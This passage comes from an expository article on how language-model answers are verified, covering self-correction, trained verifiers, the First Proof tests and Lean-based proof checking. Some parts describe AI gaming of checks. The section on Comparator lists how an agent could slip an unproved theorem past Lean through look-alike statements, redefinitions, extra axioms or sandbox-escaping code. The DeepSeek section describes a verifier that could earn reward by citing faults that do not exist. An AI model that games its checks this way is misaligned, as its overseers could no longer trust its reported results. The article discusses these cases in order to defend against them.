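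For this reason, Iyengar recommends using a small set of questions with known answers to choose the model, the number of samples and the strictness of the check. In tests on new questions, some version of this method always came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

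Sometimes parts of an answer can be checked even when no checker can judge the whole. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that several answers often make or deny the same claim. If half of the answers to a question about a scan depend on its being an MRI, checking that claim counts for some answers and against the others. In an ideal case, six yes-or-no claims can distinguish 64 possible answers, so six checks find the right one. Checking whole answers one at a time takes 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

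The gains were much smaller in practice. With 16 answers per question on four sets of medical image questions, the method beat a majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points in accuracy, and on two of the sets the difference could have been chance. A language model made most of the checks on individual claims, and those checks were barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The pool of answers also limited the gains. On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of them none of the 16 answers was right.

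## When a model checks and revises its own answers

A user with no tests or reward model can still ask the language model to check its own work. After the model writes an answer, the user prompts it to look for mistakes, then prompts it again for a revised answer. This relies on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than finding one.

### Is judging easier than finding?

Some tasks have answers that are quick to check. In graph coloring, the solver gives every point of a network one of a few colors so that no two linked points share a color. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds such a coloring, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But a program can check a proposed coloring by looking once at each link. Factoring a large number is similar, because a program can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A program can also check a formal proof quickly.

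For other tasks, the advantage is small or unknown. Checking that 2,746 + 3,158 = 5,904 takes about as much work as adding the numbers. The claim that a network cannot be colored with three colors has no known short check that works in every case. People mostly assume that proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are easier to check than to write, because mathematicians find them so. Language models did not show the same advantage in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models trained only to get final answers right often declared wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious.

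A check that is quick for a program may not be easy for a language model. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that the complexity of a task matters little if a model works more like approximate retrieval than like an algorithm. To check a coloring, a model has to read each link and the colors at its two ends correctly, and it can make mistakes doing this just as it can when it writes a coloring.

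Researchers call the difference between the two abilities the generation–verification gap. One way to measure it is to compare how often a model acting as checker accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts can mislead. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 500 proposed graph colorings, of which 118 were right. Its verdict was correct 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every coloring would have scored 76.4%. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the right colorings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a coloring was right.

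Another measure has a model score several of its own answers, then compares the quality of the top-scored answer with the average. If the scores carry no information, the top-scored answer will be no better than average. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had seen models reject steps from proofs the models themselves had written. They turned such contradictions into a metric, the Epistemic Stability Index, on which even the top models did badly.

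### A revision loop with two rates

Suppose each round of revision fixes a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. This is the earlier model of error and recovery in long tasks, with rounds of revision in place of steps. Accuracy $x$ stops changing when the answers lost equal the answers gained, or $b\,x = c\,(1-x)$, which gives the limit

$$x^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

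Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by $1-b-c$, so the accuracy $x_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

$$x_k - x^* = (1-b-c)^k\,(x_0 - x^*)$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the limit is 80%. If a model starts at 80% and gives 100 answers, a round fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy stays at 80% no matter how many rounds are run. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round and 69% after two. A model that starts at 95% falls to 91% after one round.

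A round of revision improves accuracy only if $c/b$ is greater than the current odds of being right, $x/(1-x)$. At 80% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 4, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. Revision therefore becomes harder to justify as first answers improve, unless it leaves nearly all the right answers unchanged.

If the system rewrites only the answers that its checker rejects, $b$ is the false rejection rate times the chance that rewriting a right answer makes it wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, $b$ is zero, and accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as $c$ stays above zero. But $c$ probably falls from round to round, because the easy mistakes are fixed first, and on some questions $c$ may be zero from the start.

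### What the answer key had hidden

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that in some of these papers, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was right. That sets $b$ to zero by using information a real user would not have.

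Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question. But replacing wrong answers with up to two random guesses among the remaining options would have raised accuracy to about 88%. When Huang and colleagues had the model revise without the answer key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of revision and was 41.8% after two.

GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the answer key. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers on the 200 questions tested. At 95.5% accuracy, a round has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate it spoils right ones to break even. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of these problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix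 a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with all of them.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" gives two other reasons for the earlier optimism. First, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers, had been compared with a single answer, and it scored higher. But when debate and majority voting each used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%. Second, self-correction had appeared to raise a score on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When the original prompt included those instructions, the first answer scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

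Stechly and colleagues tested up to 15 rounds of checking and revision on puzzles that a program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player writes a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscure names for the actions. GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, names first error | Exact checker, same prompt up to 15 times |
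|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

On graph coloring, GPT-4's bad verdicts explain only part of the drop in accuracy. If every retry had been as good as the first attempt, acceptance rates like GPT-4's would have left accuracy at about 13%. It fell to 2%, so the later colorings were also worse. In its criticisms, GPT-4 cited links that did not exist and often missed the real conflict, and these criticisms were included in the next prompt. In Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

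Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. That fits three of the four tasks, but in Blocksworld naming the first error gave 87%, compared with 68% for plain retries, which is too large a difference to dismiss.

### Training a model to find faults

These experiments used models from 2023 without specific training in checking their own work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, included that training in DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, generated attempts with a model, and had mathematicians score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's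 faults and predicts its score. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it justifies the score with faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

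They also trained the model that writes the proofs to review them. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward, provided the output is in the right format, is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the model gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-review. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model reports the flaws accurately and nothing if it claims a perfect score. A correct proof with an accurate review earns 1.

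As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot, and human labels took longer to produce. In the last two rounds of training, software produced the labels instead. It ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every fault reported. If enough reviews gave the same lowest score and survived the vote, the proof got that score. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. However, a proof also gets a 1 when every review misses its fault, and this trains the next verifier to accept that fault.

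For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferably ones that report a fault, and writes a new proof from each proof-review pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 reviews, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify the faults in its own proofs.

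Shao and colleagues also measured the gap directly on problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. They ran 32 separate chains of revision, and the proof that the model itself scored highest was much better than the average of the 32. But their own verifier graded these proofs, and it may miss the same errors as the model that chose the proof, so the human grades in the competitions are stronger evidence.

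### Hiding the working from the checker

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a mathematical research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes its three parts: a generator, a verifier and a reviser, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model. The verifier can approve a solution, send it to the reviser for small repairs or send the problem back to the generator. This repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

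Feng and colleagues found that a model notices flaws it had overlooked while writing if it sees only the finished solution, without the working that led to it, and gets a suitable prompt. They offer two possible reasons: training may encourage models to bluff, or a long line of reasoning may act as misleading support for its own conclusion. They do not describe any special training for the verifier.

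On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any amount of computation tested. It returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 96% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Returning nothing for the rest saves a mathematician from reading many bad proofs.

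The results were much worse on harder questions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an earlier version on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians could judge 200 of these and found 137, or 68.5%, fundamentally flawed. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The precision ceiling predicts this kind of result when right answers are rare. Nobody graded the other 488 outputs, so the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers are unknown.

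Other groups have built similar loops from models they did not train. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one such system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems using models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, far more than the same models solved without it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which divides the work the way DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier do. One agent proposes errors in a proof, and another decides whether they are real.

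*QED* (2026), an open-source system for research problems, separates the prover from the verifier because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. The paper reports this as a false-positive rate of zero, using the term for the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. The term usually means the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepted. With only 17 cases, the true share of wrong proofs among those accepted could be as high as 16%.

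### When the judges share a mistake

If each review has an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 reviews will all miss it about once in 850 cases. But if the model cannot recognize the flaw at all, 64 reviews are no better than one. Different models can also fail to recognize the same flaw.

Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B to the MATH-500 problems. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

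A majority vote among judges amplifies whichever verdict most of them give. In an invented example, suppose any given judge has a 90% chance of accepting each right answer and a 70% chance of accepting each wrong answer that looks plausible. Three in ten wrong answers look plausible, and the rest are never accepted. A single judge then accepts 90% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. A very large panel accepts practically all the right answers, but also practically all the plausible wrong ones, which make up 30% of wrong answers. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 81% with a single judge to 77% with the panel.

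In general, let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ votes accepts, with $k$ odd. Iyengar proves that, on a given question, $k$ votes lower the precision ceiling compared with one vote exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

so extra votes do harm when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in false acceptances is not enough by itself.

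On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger, so the condition holds for the pooled figures. Question by question, nine votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, so the extra votes mainly wasted computation. On the GPQA science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. With 64 samples, this added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. Whether extra votes help can thus depend on the subject, and a user has to measure the effect.

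Shared errors are especially harmful when a system builds on the claims its judges approve. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two recent mathematical agents, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims based on a language model's review. Danus keeps these claims in a store that many parallel workers use, so a plausible false lemma could end up in all their proofs.

### First Proof

The clearest public test of these loops on research mathematics began in February 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered the questions but had not released the answers. Anyone could submit proofs before the official ones came out on February 13.

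OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first rated six of its proofs (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as highly likely to be correct. A week later, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) withdrew that judgment on problem 2, after the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis showed the proof was wrong. OpenAI still gave the other five a high chance of being correct, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts agree.

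OpenAI's staff had passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, asked the model to expand some arguments after experts commented, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts. This process did not catch the wrong proof, so the mistake cannot be attributed to the model alone. One failure among six proofs is too little data to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a confident verdict from this kind of process still needed outside review.

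*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of Google DeepMind's Aletheia, each with a different base model and no human help in producing the proofs. Both runs produced proofs for the same six of the ten problems, and nine of the twelve proofs were correct. One run had a fatal error on problem 7 and an inadequate proof of problem 8, and the other misread problem 5. Counting only the better proof for each problem, Aletheia solved all six, although two of the seven experts consulted on problem 8 thought the better proof of it was incomplete. The team used its own expertise to choose the better proofs.

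The proof of problem 7 still contained a fatal error after two layers of checking. Aletheia's own verifier approved the proof. Gemini, prompted to go through it line by line as a journal referee, then rated it fixable and revised it, but did not remove the error. The proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule needs. The official comments on the problem mention this fallacy.

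*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the same proof to test a checking agent. GPT-5.4, from a different company, also had difficulty refuting it precisely, because explicit counterexamples are scarce on the web and outside what the model had learned. Using a model from a second company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. The extra referee prompt still helped, since it stopped a wrong proof of problem 3 from the other run.

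The organizers made the next round a formal benchmark. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built systems on ten new problems. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it needed at most minor corrections, and at least one system passed on seven of the problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten. The test took place in spring 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

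Some of the university systems improved on the models they were built from, at considerable cost. They also tried to check citations, but referees still found many failures, including papers cited for results they do not contain. Feng and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Aletheia. Training it to use web search largely stopped it from inventing papers, but it still misquoted real ones.

The referees' most common complaint was that the proofs gave great detail on routine parts but too little on the hardest step, sometimes only a reference to "standard arguments". Such gaps are hard for a model to judge because sometimes the standard argument does exist. QED had encountered the same problem, and it requires its prover to mark the key original steps of each proof and its verifier to enforce this rule.

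## External checkers that turn wrong answers into missing ones

Unit tests, reward models and language-model judges all accept some wrong answers, so a system that keeps sampling on a hard question will often submit one. Some exact tasks, such as factoring and formal proof, have better checkers. If such a checker rejects every sample, the user gets no answer, which usually does less harm than a wrong one.

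### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a right one. In the notation used for the precision ceiling, soundness means $f = 0$ and completeness means $t = 1$. Each property must hold for every answer to every question, so a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a million is not sound. A search through many millions of candidates will probably find a wrong answer that it accepts.

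It is easy to make a checker that is only sound, by rejecting everything, or only complete, by accepting everything. A checker for factoring can be both. To check that 8,051 = 83 × 97, a program confirms that both factors are greater than 1 and that their product is 8,051. Many useful checkers are sound but incomplete. For example, Lean rejects a correct proof if the proof omits a step that mathematicians would consider obvious, or if checking it takes longer than the time limit.

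With $f = 0$, the precision ceiling $a/s$ becomes $tp/tp = 1$, and the success rate with $N$ samples is

$$1-(1-tp)^N$$

In the earlier example with a 1% success rate and 100 samples, the system submitted a right answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 84% of the time. If the checker still accepted 90% of right answers but no wrong ones, the system would submit a right answer about 60% of the time and nothing the other 40%.

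### How long the wait is

Let $E$ be the expected number of attempts before the checker accepts one. The system always makes a first attempt. With probability $1-tp$ the checker rejects it, and the system is back where it started, so

$$E = 1 + (1-tp)\,E \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E = \frac{1}{tp}$$

If the checker is complete, meaning it accepts every right answer, the average number of attempts needed is $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt is right. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average. Half the searches end within 693 attempts, but 37% take more than 1,000 and one in 20 takes about 3,000 or more. If each attempt costs ten cents, including the check, an answer costs 100 dollars on average. A checker that rejects half of the right answers doubles both the average number of attempts and the average cost.

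At a success rate $p$ of one in a trillion, a right answer would cost 100 billion dollars on average. If truncation has removed a token that every right answer needs, $p$ is exactly zero and the search never ends. A checker only selects from what the model writes, so it can't help with a question the model never gets right.

Users seldom know $p$ in advance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt for half the problems in a set, and never solves the rest. After 300 rejections on one problem, the chance that the model can solve it at all falls from 50% to about 5%. Another attempt cannot add a wrong answer, but it costs money.

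What happened in failed attempts may be a better guide to whether to try again than how many there were. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a system that uses failed attempts to estimate the cost of another attempt and its chance of success, then decides whether to keep trying or break the problem down in a new way. On a subset of PutnamBench, a collection of formally stated competition problems, the system cut costs by an average of 28.9% compared with a fixed schedule, without solving fewer problems.

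### What different checkers establish

Grammar-constrained decoding gives the weakest guarantee. At each step, software finds the tokens that could continue a string that fits a given grammar, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. Developers use this so that another program can read the output. But the grammar controls only the output's form. For 2,746 + 3,158, a grammar that requires a four-digit number allows the correct answer, 5,904, and 8,999 wrong ones.

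A grammar can turn missing answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model would reply "I don't know" 70% of the time, give the right sum 10% of the time and give a wrong one 20% of the time. If the grammar blocks the first token of "I don't know" and changes nothing else, the model always gives a number and is wrong two times out of three.

Letting the model use a calculator or run code makes the computation exact, but the model still has to turn the problem into a calculation. Suppose a coat costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. A model might enter 40 × 1.2 and get 48, when the right calculation is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The calculator has no information about coats or discounts, so it cannot detect the mistake. If the model sets up the calculation correctly 97% of the time, and then runs it and copies the result correctly 99% of the time, it is right about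 96% of the time.

Tests check whether a program does what it should, but only on the chosen inputs. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but fails on 2100, which is not a leap year. Weak unit tests therefore put a ceiling on precision. Tests avoid this limit when they cover every possible input, as they can for the 200 inputs to one column of a pocket calculator or the 2,446 worksheet views of Mohsenvand's network.

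A constraint solver can cover far more cases than anyone could test one by one. A programmer gives it the function and the official leap-year rule and asks for a year for which the two give different answers. The solver may find one, such as 2100. If it proves that no such year exists among the numbers the program can store, the function is right for all of them, which is more than four billion for 32-bit numbers. The solver may also run out of time before it does either.

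Proof checkers can handle infinitely many cases, such as sums of any length. Somebody has to supply the proof, though, whereas a constraint solver searches for its own. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests uses outside mathematics, such as proving that a set of security policies is consistent or that a smart contract never creates more than a stated liability. With either tool, the guarantee covers every case in the specification and nothing outside it.

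### How a model and Lean produce a proof together

Most of the proof systems discussed here use Lean with Mathlib, its library of formalized mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn.

Work on a theorem starts from a file that states it and leaves a gap for the proof. This example states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

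```lean
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The word "sorry" marks the gap. Lean compiles the file but warns that the theorem has no proof yet.

The model then proposes a proof. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself, so the model can write $m = a + a$ and $n = b + b$. It must then find a number that gives $m + n$ when added to itself. Suppose it wrongly proposes $ab$.

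When Lean compiles this attempt, it fails at the claim that $a + a + b + b = ab + ab$ and returns an error message identifying the line. The surrounding software puts the failed proof and the message into the next prompt, and the model writes a revision. If the model replaces $ab$ with $a + b$, one of Lean's automatic routines can prove the resulting equation. The kernel then verifies the whole proof, and the loop ends.

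The kernel checks whatever the model and the automatic routines produce, so neither has to be reliable for the theorem to be right. *AIProver* (2026) describes recent agents for research mathematics as repeating this loop of generating and checking until the proof passes or the agent hits an error it can't resolve.

The design goes back at least to 2024, when Kambhampati and colleagues proposed it for planning under the name LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, and external critics examine it. Some critics are programs that check whether the plan would work, for example by confirming that each action is possible at its point in the plan. Others judge style. The software combines their objections into the next prompt and returns a plan only when the critics accept it. Stechly and colleagues, from the same research group, used such a loop with an exact checker in their puzzle tests.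 Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models could not plan or check plans by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the guarantee that every returned plan has passed the critics does not depend on the model's abilities.

Lean makes long proofs easier to find by checking parts of them. A model can state several lemmas, leave a gap for the proof of each, and prove the main theorem from them. If Lean accepts that outline, only the lemmas remain. Suppose there are six, and the model can prove each one in a tenth of its attempts. An answer that has to prove all six at once succeeds once in a million attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the system keeps those that pass, the expected number is only 60. With $k$ lemmas and success rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the expected number of attempts falls from

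$$\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{p_k}$$

A sound checker also prevents the compounding of errors that limits other long tasks. Liu and colleagues required the share of wrong steps among accepted ones to shrink as the task got longer. With a sound checker that share is zero, so an accepted proof with 1,000 steps is as certain as one with ten. However, Lean will accept a proof outline that depends on a false lemma, and no number of attempts can then prove that lemma.

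Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works this way. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions. The simplest runs independent agents, each a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean. A second version also lets the agents call AlphaProof, an older system for olympiad problems, to fill gaps. A third instead lets them share unfinished proofs, which a smaller Gemini model rates for plausibility and novelty. The full version has both additions. The smaller model's ratings can be wrong, but they only influence which unfinished proof an agent works on next. A bad rating can therefore waste money but can't get a false theorem accepted.

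Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that their most capable agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The simplest version of the agent could prove the same nine Erdős results, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

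The agent left the other 344 Erdős problems without an answer. Aletheia's language-model verifier had accepted so many flawed answers that mathematicians had to read about 200 to find the 13 that answered the intended question. With Lean, mathematicians did not have to read the failed attempts. Some read them anyway, and told Tsoukalas and colleagues that the failures had helped them understand the problem. They could go straight to the remaining gaps in a partial formal proof.

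### Stopping an agent from getting around the check

A capable agent may find ways to get a file through Lean without errors and without proving the theorem, so an error-free run is not quite a sound check. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a stricter procedure that uses Comparator, a program maintained by Lean's developers. Comparator works from a trusted copy of the theorem statement and treats everything the agent submits as untrusted.

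An agent could, for instance, prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Comparator requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match the trusted copy exactly. An agent could also assume the result as an axiom or leave a "sorry" in the proof. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and a "sorry" counts as an extra one. Lean also has an option that skips the kernel during compilation, so Comparator runs the entire proof through the kernel again. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, where malicious code can't change the verdict. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

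Adamczewski and Bloom used this procedure on 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen from the open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest. An AI system could resolve a conjecture by proving it or its negation. Each of five systems got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the conjectures and the other four resolved none.

Those scores depend on the models and the budget as much as on the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's website, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Several of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. A success rate that is effectively zero for one model may be high enough to be useful for the next.

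### Ten proofs and a Millennium Prize problem

OpenAI used Lean differently in two of the best-known results of 2026. Its models first found each proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translated it into Lean.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on August 1, covers subjects from sphere packing to the hardness of a lattice problem related to cryptography. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. People wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. Quartz reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

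OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who read that as the cost per problem, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Estimating how often the model solves open problems requires that number. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems, for example, ten successes would be a rate of 1%. The number does not affect whether the ten proofs are correct, because a sound checker accepts no wrong proofs, however many problems are tried.

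The second result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that began on September 1. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that require a proof that flows stay smooth, and other groups the versions that require a disproof.

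Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents finished a proof that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop infinite speeds. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof and check it in Lean.

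The $1/p$ formula does not apply to this search, because the attempts were not independent. The agents built on one another's work, and OpenAI steered them and switched to a better version of the model. All of this presumably raised the chance of success as the search went on.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would contain 130,000 serious mistakes at a rate of one per million tokens. Nobody has to find them all, because the kernel checked every step of the final proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The article adds that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem they wanted.

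### One sign error and three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

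Suppose, for example, that paper A needs an object for which the quantity $5 - (2 - k)$ is zero, where $k$ is a positive number. The paper mistakenly simplifies the quantity to $3 - k$ and concludes that the object exists when $k = 3$. The correct simplification is $3 + k$, which is never zero for positive $k$, so there is no such object. Papers B and C start from this object and prove results about it. Every step that B and C add may be valid, and a referee could read either paper closely without finding the mistake, because it is in A.

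None of the three manuscripts had a Lean proof. Lean would have rejected the false equation in the example. If the model had left a gap there instead, the gap would also have shown up in B and C, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems.

By itself, though, this episode is weak evidence for formalization. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, so a single error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without a Lean proof even if formalization made no difference. The way the kernel works is the better reason to trust the formalized results. We also can't infer much about the error rate of the other manuscripts from three withdrawals in a day, since nobody could have read hundreds of research papers carefully in that time.

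### What checking costs when no checker is ready

Formalizing mathematics by hand used to be extremely slow. Cook quotes a 2005 estimate of one working week, or 40 hours, for each page of an undergraduate textbook. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. The 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would then take

$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800$$

hours of work, compared with the 17 hours that OpenAI's model took. Cook calls this a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude. But he is comparing a person's working hours with the time that a computer system ran, and OpenAI's post does not say how much computing the formalization used. The saving in money could be much smaller.

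Taylor's experience is better evidence that formalization has become practical. He had taken one course on Lean and says he was probably its worst student. In early 2026, he and a colleague used language models to formalize two of their joint papers within a month. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have since done the same with their own papers. He estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that a model had formalized his papers correctly.

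Formalizing research papers can still be a lot of work, even for agents. *AIProver* notes that papers often depend on long chains of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent system that formalized the main theorems of two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

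If a model finds a correct argument but can't formalize it, the system returns nothing, just as it would for a wrong argument. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. They also say Lean's axioms may settle neither a conjecture nor its negation, in which case there is no proof to find.

Some open problems ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. The benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has a separate checking program for each of its 50 problems. These programs take a lot of work to write, and some accept strong numerical evidence in place of proof. In July 2026, two problems were removed from the benchmark because their programs didn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough. A program that tests objects also can't confirm that no suitable object exists. The benchmark's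 makers estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

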